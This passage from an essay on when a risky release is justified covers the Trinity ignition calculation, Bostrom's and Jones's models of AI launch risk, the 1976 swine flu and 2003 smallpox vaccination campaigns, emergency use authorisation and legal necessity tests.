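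Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the problem in a secret report. The fire could spread only if the burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. The physicists compared the two rates at different temperatures. Even though they chose values that exaggerated the danger wherever they did not know the real ones, the losses were greater than the gains. The safety margin shrank as the air got hotter, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could reach the most worrying temperatures. Even at those temperatures, the hot electrons would lose extra energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

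The August 1946 report, written a year after the first atomic test, still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that he thought the risk had been greater at the first test, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

Compton is said to have set a precise limit on the acceptable risk, but the evidence for this is poor. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for an article in 1959. According to Inside Science, she wrote that he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times lower, and describes it as the calculated risk rather than the limit. Bethe later said that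 Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of vaporising the earth.

Even a risk as small as the reported limit of three in a million was equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. That figure leaves out future generations. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Suppose that the bomb would have cut the chance of Nazi domination by ten percentage points and that nothing else could have ignited the atmosphere. A break-even risk of three in a million then implies that the end of mankind would be about 33,000 times worse than Nazi domination. People who said "Better dead than Red" made the opposite judgment, that communist rule would be worse than death.

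Germany had surrendered by the time of the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, so preventing a Nazi victory no longer justified any risk.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A calculation can show that a disaster is almost impossible and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

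P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates the chance of disaster assuming its argument is sound. Suppose that estimate is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed. If it is flawed, suppose the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

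One flaw in a thousand is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them checked as carefully as the best journals do. Nuclear physicists have made serious mistakes too. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of six megatons, within a range of four to eight, but got 15 because they had wrongly ignored the contribution of lithium-7. The excess alone was about 600 times the Hiroshima explosion, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026). The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

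The same difficulty arose when critics feared that particle colliders might destroy the earth. Physicists estimated that a collider at Brookhaven, New York, had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

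The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The physicists had treated the earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but every observer would be on a surviving planet even if the collisions often destroyed planets. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they found an even lower risk, although nobody could have known that in advance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference on global catastrophes spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no single argument can justify that much confidence in a machine's safety.

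Compton's supposed limit of three in a million was close to the lowest risk that one argument can establish. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the resulting risk is a third of that limit. If the chance of a flaw is one in a hundred, the risk is more than three times the limit. Ord and colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculation and looking for independent arguments. The safety case for a later collider did this with black holes. It argued that they would evaporate, that any which didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

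Advanced AI is different because nobody has a well-tested theory from which to calculate a risk of one in a million. People who worry about an AI catastrophe often put its chance at several per cent or more. Allowing for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is flawed makes little difference when the estimate is that large, and a mistake could just as easily have made it too high as too low.

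### Tiny chances and precaution in both directions

If the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny change in its probability can outweigh everything else. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's whole future, by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies that the future is worth at least 10¹⁶ lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom recalls warning years ago against using Bostrom's claim to guide policy.

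If D is that large, the formula would rule out almost any release that made a disaster even slightly more likely. But a rival might also threaten the whole future, by starting a nuclear war or releasing an unsafe AI. L would then be just as large, and an advocate could justify almost any release by claiming that it lowered the probability of that threat slightly more than it raised the probability of a disaster. The decision would depend on differences in probability too small for anyone to estimate.

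Ord and colleagues consider whether their own reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two events, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses cancel out. This is a good reason to ignore dangers without a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't settle the case of advanced AI, where there are plausible mechanisms for harm from both release and delay.

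Anyone who says "when in doubt, wait" assumes that waiting is safer. Bostrom lists several ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capabilities could jump when it ended. Development could move to secret military projects or less careful countries. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to pause later, when it mattered more. Enforcing a long pause might require a powerful system of control that remained after the pause ended. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, so his list shows only that a pause has risks too.

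If releasing a model and delaying its release could both end in catastrophe, a government cannot choose between them just by trying to avoid the worst outcome. It can also compare how reversible they are. Waiting is favoured because the government can end a delay later but cannot recall an open-weight model, unless the rival could use the delay to gain an equally permanent advantage.

### The argument from disease

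Bostrom's argument for superintelligence starts from the deaths that continue while humanity waits. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching it raises life expectancy when

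(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%.

The break-even formula gives the same result if there is no rival or other source of disaster, the benefit B is the 1,360 extra years, and the disaster D is the loss of all 1,400. The result depends heavily on how well the medicine works. Bostrom finds that the break-even risk would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

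The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today and k the rate at which safety work reduces it. The delay that gives the highest life expectancy is

t* = (1/k) × ln( p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁) ).

If this is negative, it is best to launch at once. Rearranging the formula shows that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). The second column of the table gives this risk, and the others give some of Bostrom's delays for different risks of launching today.

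| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk falls to | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If people can wait and safety work halves the risk every year, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 3.4%. Launching at a very high risk makes sense in this model only if safety work achieves almost nothing.

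These delays may be longer than a competitor can accept. The American lead over China averages seven months. In that time, safety work that halves the risk each year would reduce a 20% risk only to about 13%. Waiting the full 2.6 years would probably require some cooperation from China.

The best delay also depends on how much people value future years. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the distant centuries of extra life count for little. With a 20% risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay then grows from eight months to 2.6 years. Ordinary medicine could also make waiting less dangerous. If ageing-related decline were about to slow by 90% without advanced AI, Bostrom calculates that people could wait 50 years with the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten.

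He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is built, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them, so he favours a pause before wide deployment. In a version of the model with safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, coming sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old and sick people have less time to wait, so they gain more from an early launch. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off people would make the best date earlier.

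Haggstrom objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, who were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks for a chance to live to 1,000, and says that at least a solid majority of the world's population would need to consent to such a launch. In a reply to another critic, Bostrom said that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but thinks it may form part of a more complete view. Counting future people changes the answer a great deal. In a 2003 paper that did so, Bostrom found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

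### Averting other catastrophes

Superintelligence might also protect humanity from engineered diseases or nuclear war. The risk from these threats builds up every year, while the risk from launching a superintelligence comes mostly at launch. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and a safe superintelligence would prevent them, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk. The wait is worthwhile if ten years of safety work would cut the launch risk by more than that.

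*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the threat against the risk of release continuously. It finds that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. Binder therefore worries that better safety techniques may not always reduce the risk to humanity, because they may tempt selfish actors to launch sooner.

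Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that economic growth can reduce the total danger even if it raises the danger in the short term. Faster growth would shorten the current period, in which humanity can build weapons that might destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. The argument works only if people spend more on safety as they get richer.

### Economic growth against extinction

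In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He assumes people have *log utility*, meaning each doubling of consumption improves their lives by the same amount. At Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton seminar series, he reported that the best choice would be to use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold (e^(0.1 × 40) ≈ 55), with a one-in-three chance of extinction (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* quotes Jones as calling this result surprising.

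The acceptable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. With log utility (γ = 1), a 55-fold rise in consumption adds about four units of utility (ln 55 ≈ 4). If γ = 2, the same rise adds 0.98 units (1 − 1/55), and no amount of growth could add more than one. In a one-off version of the gamble, the acceptable risk therefore falls from about a third under log utility to 2% or less with a γ of 2 or 3. Jones finds that the same caution applies even if AI makes growth explode, provided that utility has an upper limit.

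People would accept more risk if AI lengthened their lives. If it halved death rates, even people with a γ of 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would otherwise die of something else, and dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI to someone who counts only their own survival. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes the model similarly: the benefits of growth outweigh the risk of extinction only if utility is nearly logarithmic or life expectancy rises greatly. The strongest economic case for accepting the risk is therefore that AI will cure disease, as in Bostrom's argument, rather than that it will make people rich.

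Jones says his models are meant to show which forces matter, because nobody can measure some of the inputs precisely. The models also assume a single planner who decides for everyone, with no rival who might respond. Houlden's later discussion, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth without AI and safety improvements during a pause to the model, both of which give society more reason to wait.

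In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) has since calculated how much society should pay to reduce the risk. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. On that basis, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even without counting future generations. That is more than $310 billion a year for the United States (Stanford GSB, 2026), and in some scenarios the best figure is over 20% of GDP. Jones says that even 1% is far more than anyone spends now, so a government that accepts his reasoning about risk should pay for much more safety work before it releases anything.

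## Vaccines released against epidemics that were feared but uncertain

American health officials have twice had to decide whether to vaccinate healthy people against an epidemic that might never come. In 1976 they feared swine flu, and in 2003 they feared a smallpox attack by terrorists or a hostile state. Neither epidemic came, and both vaccines harmed some of the people who received them. A fair judgement of either decision depends on what officials knew at the time and whether they changed course as they learned more, not on the outcome alone.

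### From thirteen sick soldiers to a national programme

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. Most of the flu there was an ordinary strain called Victoria, but the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four recruits, one of whom had died after an overnight hike. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned, counts 13 sick men and up to 500 others who caught the virus without falling ill. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), David Sencer, the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar, who ran the vaccination programme, put the number of infections at more than 200.

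The virus had clearly passed from person to person, and almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Leading experts assumed that a change this large in a flu virus always led to a pandemic, and many expected a pandemic about every ten years. A related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. But investigators searched New Jersey, other army camps and foreign countries for similar cases and found none.

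The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures, which they regarded as personal judgements rather than science. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist who attended, thought a pandemic very likely. Few expected one as severe as 1918's. Someone who saw a 20% chance of a pandemic, and a 20% chance that it would be that severe if it came, would have put the chance of a repeat of 1918 at one in 25. With 2% for each, the chance would have been one in 2,500.

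Officials dropped these odds as the warning moved up through the government. In a memorandum of 13 March, Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. No new case had appeared by 15 March, when David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, told the White House budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill one million Americans that year.

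Sencer and Millar recall that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of Mathews's staff raised it with the White House. But Sencer listed the link to 1918, with its death toll, as the second fact in his own memorandum. Krause (2006), in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, also describes the memory of 1918 as prominent in the decision.

### How "unknown" became a reason to act

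When Mathews asked for the probability of a pandemic, an official told him it was unknown. He reasoned that it must be greater than zero, and that this was "enough for action if you know in time". He thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that he had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

This reasoning gives the same answer whether the chance is 2% or 50%. It also makes a decision very hard to reverse, because if nobody has stated a probability, nobody can show that it has fallen. In July President Gerald Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, and Ford decided to continue. Cooper's statements were both true, but most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, since no case had appeared anywhere for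 months.

On 24 March Ford asked a group of scientists at the White House to raise their hands if they favoured going ahead, and all of them did. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts. One of the experts later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was real. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had pressed hardest for caution, had not been invited. That afternoon Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for every American.

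Several journalists suspected Ford of an election-year stunt. Neustadt and Fineberg reject that explanation because Ford's advisers had told him he could not gain politically. He would look like an alarmist if no pandemic came, and he would seem to have done too little if one did.

### Why officials rejected a stockpile

The decision to make the vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the next season's supply. Sencer and Millar explain that if the companies had slaughtered their roosters as usual, they could not have restarted production for several months. The decision whether to inject the vaccine did not have to be made in March, but Sencer's memorandum combined the two decisions into one, "go or no go", with a deadline two weeks away.

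Alexander wanted to make the vaccine and store it until swine flu appeared again. He thought doctors should be reluctant to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. According to a reporter who attended the March meeting, he asked what evidence would make the committee switch from vaccinating to storing, and nobody answered.

The CDC argued that waiting would leave too little time to vaccinate people. A flu vaccine takes two weeks to give protection, but the virus makes people ill within days. Air travellers could also carry it across the country before clinics were ready, which officials called "jet-spread". In June the CDC estimated that mass vaccination would take two or three months and that a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two. Appearances were also a reason not to wait. One of Sencer's fellow officials warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine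 sat in a refrigerator.

Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine and stood beside Ford at the announcement, had come to favour stockpiling the vaccine by June. He wanted the government to train volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area within a day or two of an outbreak. The CDC thought this impractical, but its study assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays and that many workers would have to be recruited and trained after the outbreak began. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have vaccinated their populations within two months if swine flu had returned.

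The programme's pace somewhat supports Sencer. In its best week it vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate 200 million would have taken 31 weeks. People would probably have come forward faster if the disease had been nearby. But vaccinating in advance could also have been too late, since the first injections came in October and the deadly wave of 1918 had begun in August. Other governments had the same evidence and did less. Britain planned to vaccinate only high-risk groups and kept a small stockpile.

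### Who took on the liability

In 1974 an American appeals court upheld a $200,000 award to a baby who had caught polio after receiving a vaccine, ruling that the manufacturer had not warned adequately. The companies making swine flu vaccine feared more such awards. Their insurers worried even more about the cost of fighting lawsuits, including baseless ones, from a programme of 200 million doses. In June 1976 the insurers refused to cover the vaccine, and the companies refused to bottle it without insurance. One insurance company president said that if the public was really in danger, the government should take the risk.

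Congress had little sympathy for either industry until the start of August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Swine flu seemed a possible cause for four days, until laboratory tests ruled it out. By then the scare had increased support for the bill, and Ford signed it on 12 August. Under the new law, anyone injured by the vaccine would claim against the federal government, which could then try to recover the money from others, such as a negligent manufacturer.

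The law moved the financial risk to taxpayers without making the vaccine safer. Sencer and Millar think the dispute also persuaded the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. But the insurers had refused coverage because they could not calculate the cost, not because they had found a defect. The CDC had anticipated part of the problem. In January, before the outbreak, it proposed compensating people injured by recommended vaccines, but an official returned the proposal with the note "This is not a problem."

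### Vaccination and Guillain-Barré syndrome

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people with heart conditions died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. The vaccine had not caused the deaths. Millar pointed out that about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die just after an injection. He would have been more convincing if he had said so before the programme started.

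In November a Minnesota doctor reported a patient who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, after vaccination. Reports from other states followed. The CDC's data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times more likely. The risk was still only about one in 105,000, and the risk of death about one in two million. Among 40 million people, those rates amount to about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

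The government suspended the programme on 16 December 1976. It had vaccinated more than 40 million civilians, twice as many as any earlier flu campaign, though fewer than one American in five. Officials felt they could not ask people to consent to a risk they had not yet measured. They also had almost no benefit to weigh against that risk, because only one possible case of human transmission had appeared all autumn. Sencer and Millar argue that if swine flu had been spreading, its danger would have far outweighed the small risk from the vaccine.

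In February 1977, after a different strain, Victoria flu, broke out in a Miami nursing home, the new government's health secretary, Joseph Califano, released a vaccine against both strains for the elderly and the chronically ill. The vaccine carried the same suspected risk as before, but these patients now faced a disease that was present.

### Judging the decision in March and in October

Sencer and Millar still defend the programme, arguing that when lives are at stake it is better "to err on the side of overreaction". They set its cost of $137 million against the enormous cost of a pandemic. This is a strong argument for making the vaccine but a weaker one for injecting it, because a stockpile would have cost about as much to make and would have injured nobody while in storage. They concede that the decision to begin vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves serious debate.

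A version of the break-even calculation shows how close that decision was. At one death in two million, vaccinating 200 million people would kill about 100. Suppose that, if a pandemic came, waiting for a second outbreak would cost 10,000 more lives than vaccinating in advance. Vaccinating in advance would then save lives if the chance of a pandemic was above 1%. If waiting would cost only 1,000 lives, the chance would have to be above 10%. The experts' private estimates of 2% to 20% could support either choice. (They did not know the rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome in March, although Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance, expected some complications of the nervous system.)

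It was therefore reasonable to order the vaccine in March but premature to promise then to vaccinate everyone. By October the chance of a pandemic had fallen, but officials had never said what evidence would change the plan. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a stated size. The vaccine would still have been ready, and his critics would have known what would trigger its use.

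### The smallpox campaign of 2003

Doctors knew the dangers of the smallpox vaccine well from decades of use, but they had no current outbreak to study because the disease had not occurred naturally since 1977. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, American officials feared that Iraq or a terrorist group might have the virus.

Bozzette, Boer and colleagues (2003), in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy*, calculated how likely an attack would have to be before vaccination saved more lives than it took. They used data from outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War to estimate how the disease would spread. Relias Media's *Literature Review* notes that they considered six scenarios, the mildest being a hoax. For the other five, they estimated how many people would die if officials waited for the attack, then isolated patients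 and vaccinated their contacts.

| Scenario | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Release from a laboratory | 7 |
| Infected people spreading the virus | 19 |
| Attack on a building | 300 |
| Low-impact attack on an airport | 2,735 |
| High-impact attack on an airport | 54,728 |

Vaccinating health workers across the country in advance would cause about 25 deaths. It would still be expected to save lives on balance if the chance of a building attack was above 22%, or if the chance of a high-impact airport attack was above 0.2%. Dividing the 25 deaths by these thresholds gives the number of lives the vaccination would save in each attack, about 114 in the building and 12,500 at the airport. Vaccinating health workers matters so much because they would meet the first patients before anyone had recognised the disease.

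Vaccinating the public as well would raise vaccine deaths to 482. A building attack would kill 300 people, so even a certain attack of that kind would not justify vaccinating the public. In the worst airport attack, roughly 42,000 people would still die of smallpox after health workers had been vaccinated. Even if vaccinating the public prevented all of those deaths, it would add 457 vaccine deaths, so the attack would need a probability of more than 1% to justify it. That is at least five times the threshold for vaccinating health workers.

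The balance looks even worse for an individual. If there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack that initially infects 1,000 people, each of 280 million Americans has a one in 2.8 million chance of being among them. The vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), by a CDC researcher, finds that an ordinary person under that threat would face more danger from serious reactions to the vaccine than from smallpox.

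Waiting was also safer than it had been with flu. Smallpox vaccine can prevent or weaken the disease if people receive it within a few days of exposure, so officials could use a stockpile after an attack. The epidemiologist Thomas Mack favoured this approach, according to a summary by NATAP, a health advocacy group. Experts disagreed about how widely to vaccinate after an attack. In a model cited by HealthDay, immediate mass vaccination after an attack on a large city prevented about 4,100 more deaths than starting with patients' contacts.

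Before the campaign, officials were considering vaccinating 10 million emergency workers or even every American, according to HealthDay. President George W. Bush announced a narrower plan in December 2002. It offered the vaccine first to about 500,000 health workers, then to up to 10 million other health and emergency workers. Members of the public could ask for the vaccine, but the government did not recommend it to them. The government also ordered about 500,000 military personnel to be vaccinated.

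The military largely met its target, vaccinating about 450,000 people by the end of May 2003. The civilian campaign vaccinated only about 39,000 by the end of the year, less than 8% of its first target and about 0.4% of the 10 million. Among roughly 38,000 of these volunteers, doctors reported 21 cases of inflammation of the heart or the sac around it, or about one in 1,800, and ten cases of heart attack or angina. Two people died of heart attacks. Nobody established that the vaccine had caused the heart attacks, but the evidence that it caused the inflammation was much stronger. Studies of earlier campaigns had not led officials to expect either problem, so even long experience with a product may not reveal all of its release risk.

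The campaign was struggling before the heart problems became known in March. The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the CDC on the programme, concluded in 2005 that the government had never fully explained why the campaign was needed. Volunteers knew that the vaccine could harm them, but nobody had told them how likely an attack was or what evidence there was for fearing one. Congress did not create a compensation fund for people injured by the vaccine until April, three months after vaccination began. Many hospitals and health workers declined to take part.

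By Bozzette and colleagues' figures, offering the vaccine to health workers was reasonable if officials put the chance of a large airport attack above 0.2%. Not recommending it to the public was reasonable too. The government may have had good reasons to keep its intelligence secret, but it could have published a range of probabilities or said which scenario it feared. Because it did neither, outsiders could not tell whether the threshold had been met. American investigators later found no evidence that Iraq had smallpox weapons.

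### The conditions for emergency use

In 2004 Congress wrote a version of the threat argument into law by creating the *emergency use authorisation*, which lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allow an unapproved medical product, or an unapproved use of an approved one. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hospitals to give two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, to some patients with Covid-19. It revoked the authorisation 79 days later.

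The law requires the health secretary to first declare that circumstances justify emergency use, based on an actual or potential emergency or a threat to national security. The danger must involve a serious or life-threatening disease or condition. Covid-19 easily met this test. Swine flu might have met it too, since a significant potential for an emergency is enough and the secretary doesn't have to state a probability.

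The FDA normally requires substantial evidence, usually from controlled trials, that a drug works. In an emergency, it can authorize a product if all the available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product *may* be effective. The evidence for the malaria drugs was mainly laboratory experiments and reports on small groups of patients. This lower standard allows doctors to use drugs before trials are finished, including some that turn out to be useless.

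The known and potential benefits must also outweigh the known and potential risks. Doctors had used hydroxychloroquine for decades and knew it could disturb the heart's rhythm, but they did not know how often it would do so in people severely ill with Covid-19. The FDA limited the drugs to hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial, which reduced the number exposed and protected some of the research that would answer the question.

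There must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. This is easier to satisfy than the necessity condition it resembles, because it compares the product only with approved ones. In March 2020 no drug was approved to treat Covid-19, so the malaria drugs met the condition. The law did not require regulators to consider whether patients would do better with ordinary hospital care while researchers finished their trials.

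As far as circumstances allow, patients must be told that the product has only emergency authorisation, what its benefits and risks are, and how much remains unknown. They must also be told about any alternatives and their right to refuse, although the president can waive that right for members of the armed forces. These rules partly address the complaint about the smallpox campaign, but they cover uncertainty about the product more fully than uncertainty about the threat.

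The FDA can revoke an authorisation if the product no longer meets the conditions or if public safety requires it. In June 2020 a large British trial reported that 25.7% of patients given hydroxychloroquine had died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of those given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result ruled out any large benefit. On 15 June the FDA revoked its authorisation of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, concluding that the drugs were unlikely to work and that their possible benefits no longer outweighed their risks, including serious heart problems.

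The authorisation of the malaria drugs was questionable from the start, because the evidence for them was thin even in March. Rick Bright, who led the government agency that requested it, later said he had accepted it as a compromise under political pressure to make the drugs more widely available. The conditions for authorisation had not prevented that pressure from influencing the decision. But the FDA revoked the authorisation soon after better evidence arrived, while Covid-19 was still killing hundreds of Americans a day. In 1976 Ford had no similar rule requiring him to reconsider, and he continued the vaccination programme until people were injured.

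The FDA set a higher standard for Covid-19 vaccines, which would go to healthy people. It asked for a large trial showing that a vaccine was at least 50% effective, and for safety data covering a median of two months after the last dose. A trial that met this standard could still miss a rare side effect that only monitoring after release would find. If a vaccine caused Guillain-Barré syndrome at the 1976 rate of one in 105,000, there would be about an 80% chance that no cases would appear in a trial that gave it to 22,000 people.

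## When necessity permits imposing a risk on people who did not agree to it

A surgeon who killed a healthy visitor and gave his organs to five dying patients would save a net four lives, but a court would still convict him of murder. Lower expected losses from a release are likewise not enough to show that a government or company may endanger people who never agreed to the risk. The law sometimes lets one person harm another to prevent something worse, but its conditions are stricter than a comparison of expected losses.

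### Three legal tests

On 24 December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, the city's alcalde (a mayor who was also a magistrate), John Geary, blew up the house and store of Pascal Surocco and his co-owners to stop it. The owners, who were still carrying out their goods, sued him. The trial court awarded them $7,500, but the California Supreme Court ruled in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) that Geary owed them nothing. It held that someone who destroys a house in good faith and under "apparent necessity" to stop a fire is not personally liable. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, "one stubborn person might involve a whole city in ruin". The necessity must be "clearly shown", and the judges thought it had been because the fire reached the site within minutes and spread beyond it.

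The owners therefore lost only the goods they might have saved. Another owner, Dunbar, had a stronger complaint, because referees found in *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850) that the same fire would not inevitably have destroyed his house. He sued the city and also got nothing, as the court confirmed a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*. The judges in Surocco's case knew that their rule could be harsh and hoped that the legislature would arrange compensation. They relied on *American Print Works v. Lawrence* (1847), a New Jersey case that protected owners in a different way. It allowed a citizen to destroy a building to stop a fire but made him liable for the loss if he was wrong about the necessity.

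The Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drafted in 1962 for states to copy, has a broader defence called the *choice of evils*. Under section 3.02, a person may break a criminal law if he believes this is necessary to avoid a harm, and that harm is greater than the one the law aims to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has already ruled it out. According to a textbook extract on vLex, a judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was greater.

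The Code also limits the defence when the person was careless. Suppose the woman who drove through red lights to get her husband to hospital had killed a pedestrian. If she was negligent in concluding that he was having a heart attack, she could not use the defence against a charge of negligent homicide, though she might still use it against a more serious charge. The same applies if her negligence created the emergency.

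Hoffheimer finds in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact a general necessity defence, and that the states that enacted one added significant restrictions. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* law requires the threatened harm to be imminent. Delaware's version, which appears in PocketLaw's *Justification*, also requires that the defendant was not at fault for the situation and that the harm avoided clearly outweighs the harm done.

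Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001, sets the test for necessity between countries. A state may plead necessity only if breaking an obligation was the sole way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the state contributed to the situation.

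The leading case, Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, concerned dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build together. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989 because it feared for wildlife, groundwater and Budapest's drinking water, and it argued that necessity excused the breach. The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of Article 25 and rejected the argument in 1997. The judges readily agreed that the environment was an essential interest. But Hungary's own scientists had written that they did not know enough about the risks, and the judges held that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. They added that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain to arrive.

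Hungary also had other options. It could have regularly added gravel to the river to counter erosion of its bed, or treated river water for Budapest to drink. These would have cost more, but the court held that cost was not decisive. Hungary had also helped bring about the situation, since it had asked to speed up the project three months before suspending it.

| | *Surocco v. Geary* | Model Penal Code | Article 25 |
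|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | A fire already burning nearby | Not required, though some states add it | Grave and imminent peril |
| No alternative | Destruction clearly necessary | Actor believes the act is necessary | Only way, even if others cost more |
| Proportion | One owner's property gives way to the city's safety | Harm avoided is greater | No serious damage to others' essential interests |
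| Actor helped create the danger | Not discussed | Defence lost for crimes of recklessness or negligence, if the actor was reckless or negligent | Plea fails |

Developers do not usually need a necessity defence to release a technology, because release is seldom a crime or a breach of a treaty. But these tests show what courts have required of people who harm others in an emergency, and the threat argument often does not meet them. A forecast that China may overtake the United States in AI is much closer to Hungary's fears than to a fire in the next street. Whoever pleads necessity also generally has to prove it. Under the Articles, the burden falls on the state that wants to be excused, which is often the only one that knows all the facts.

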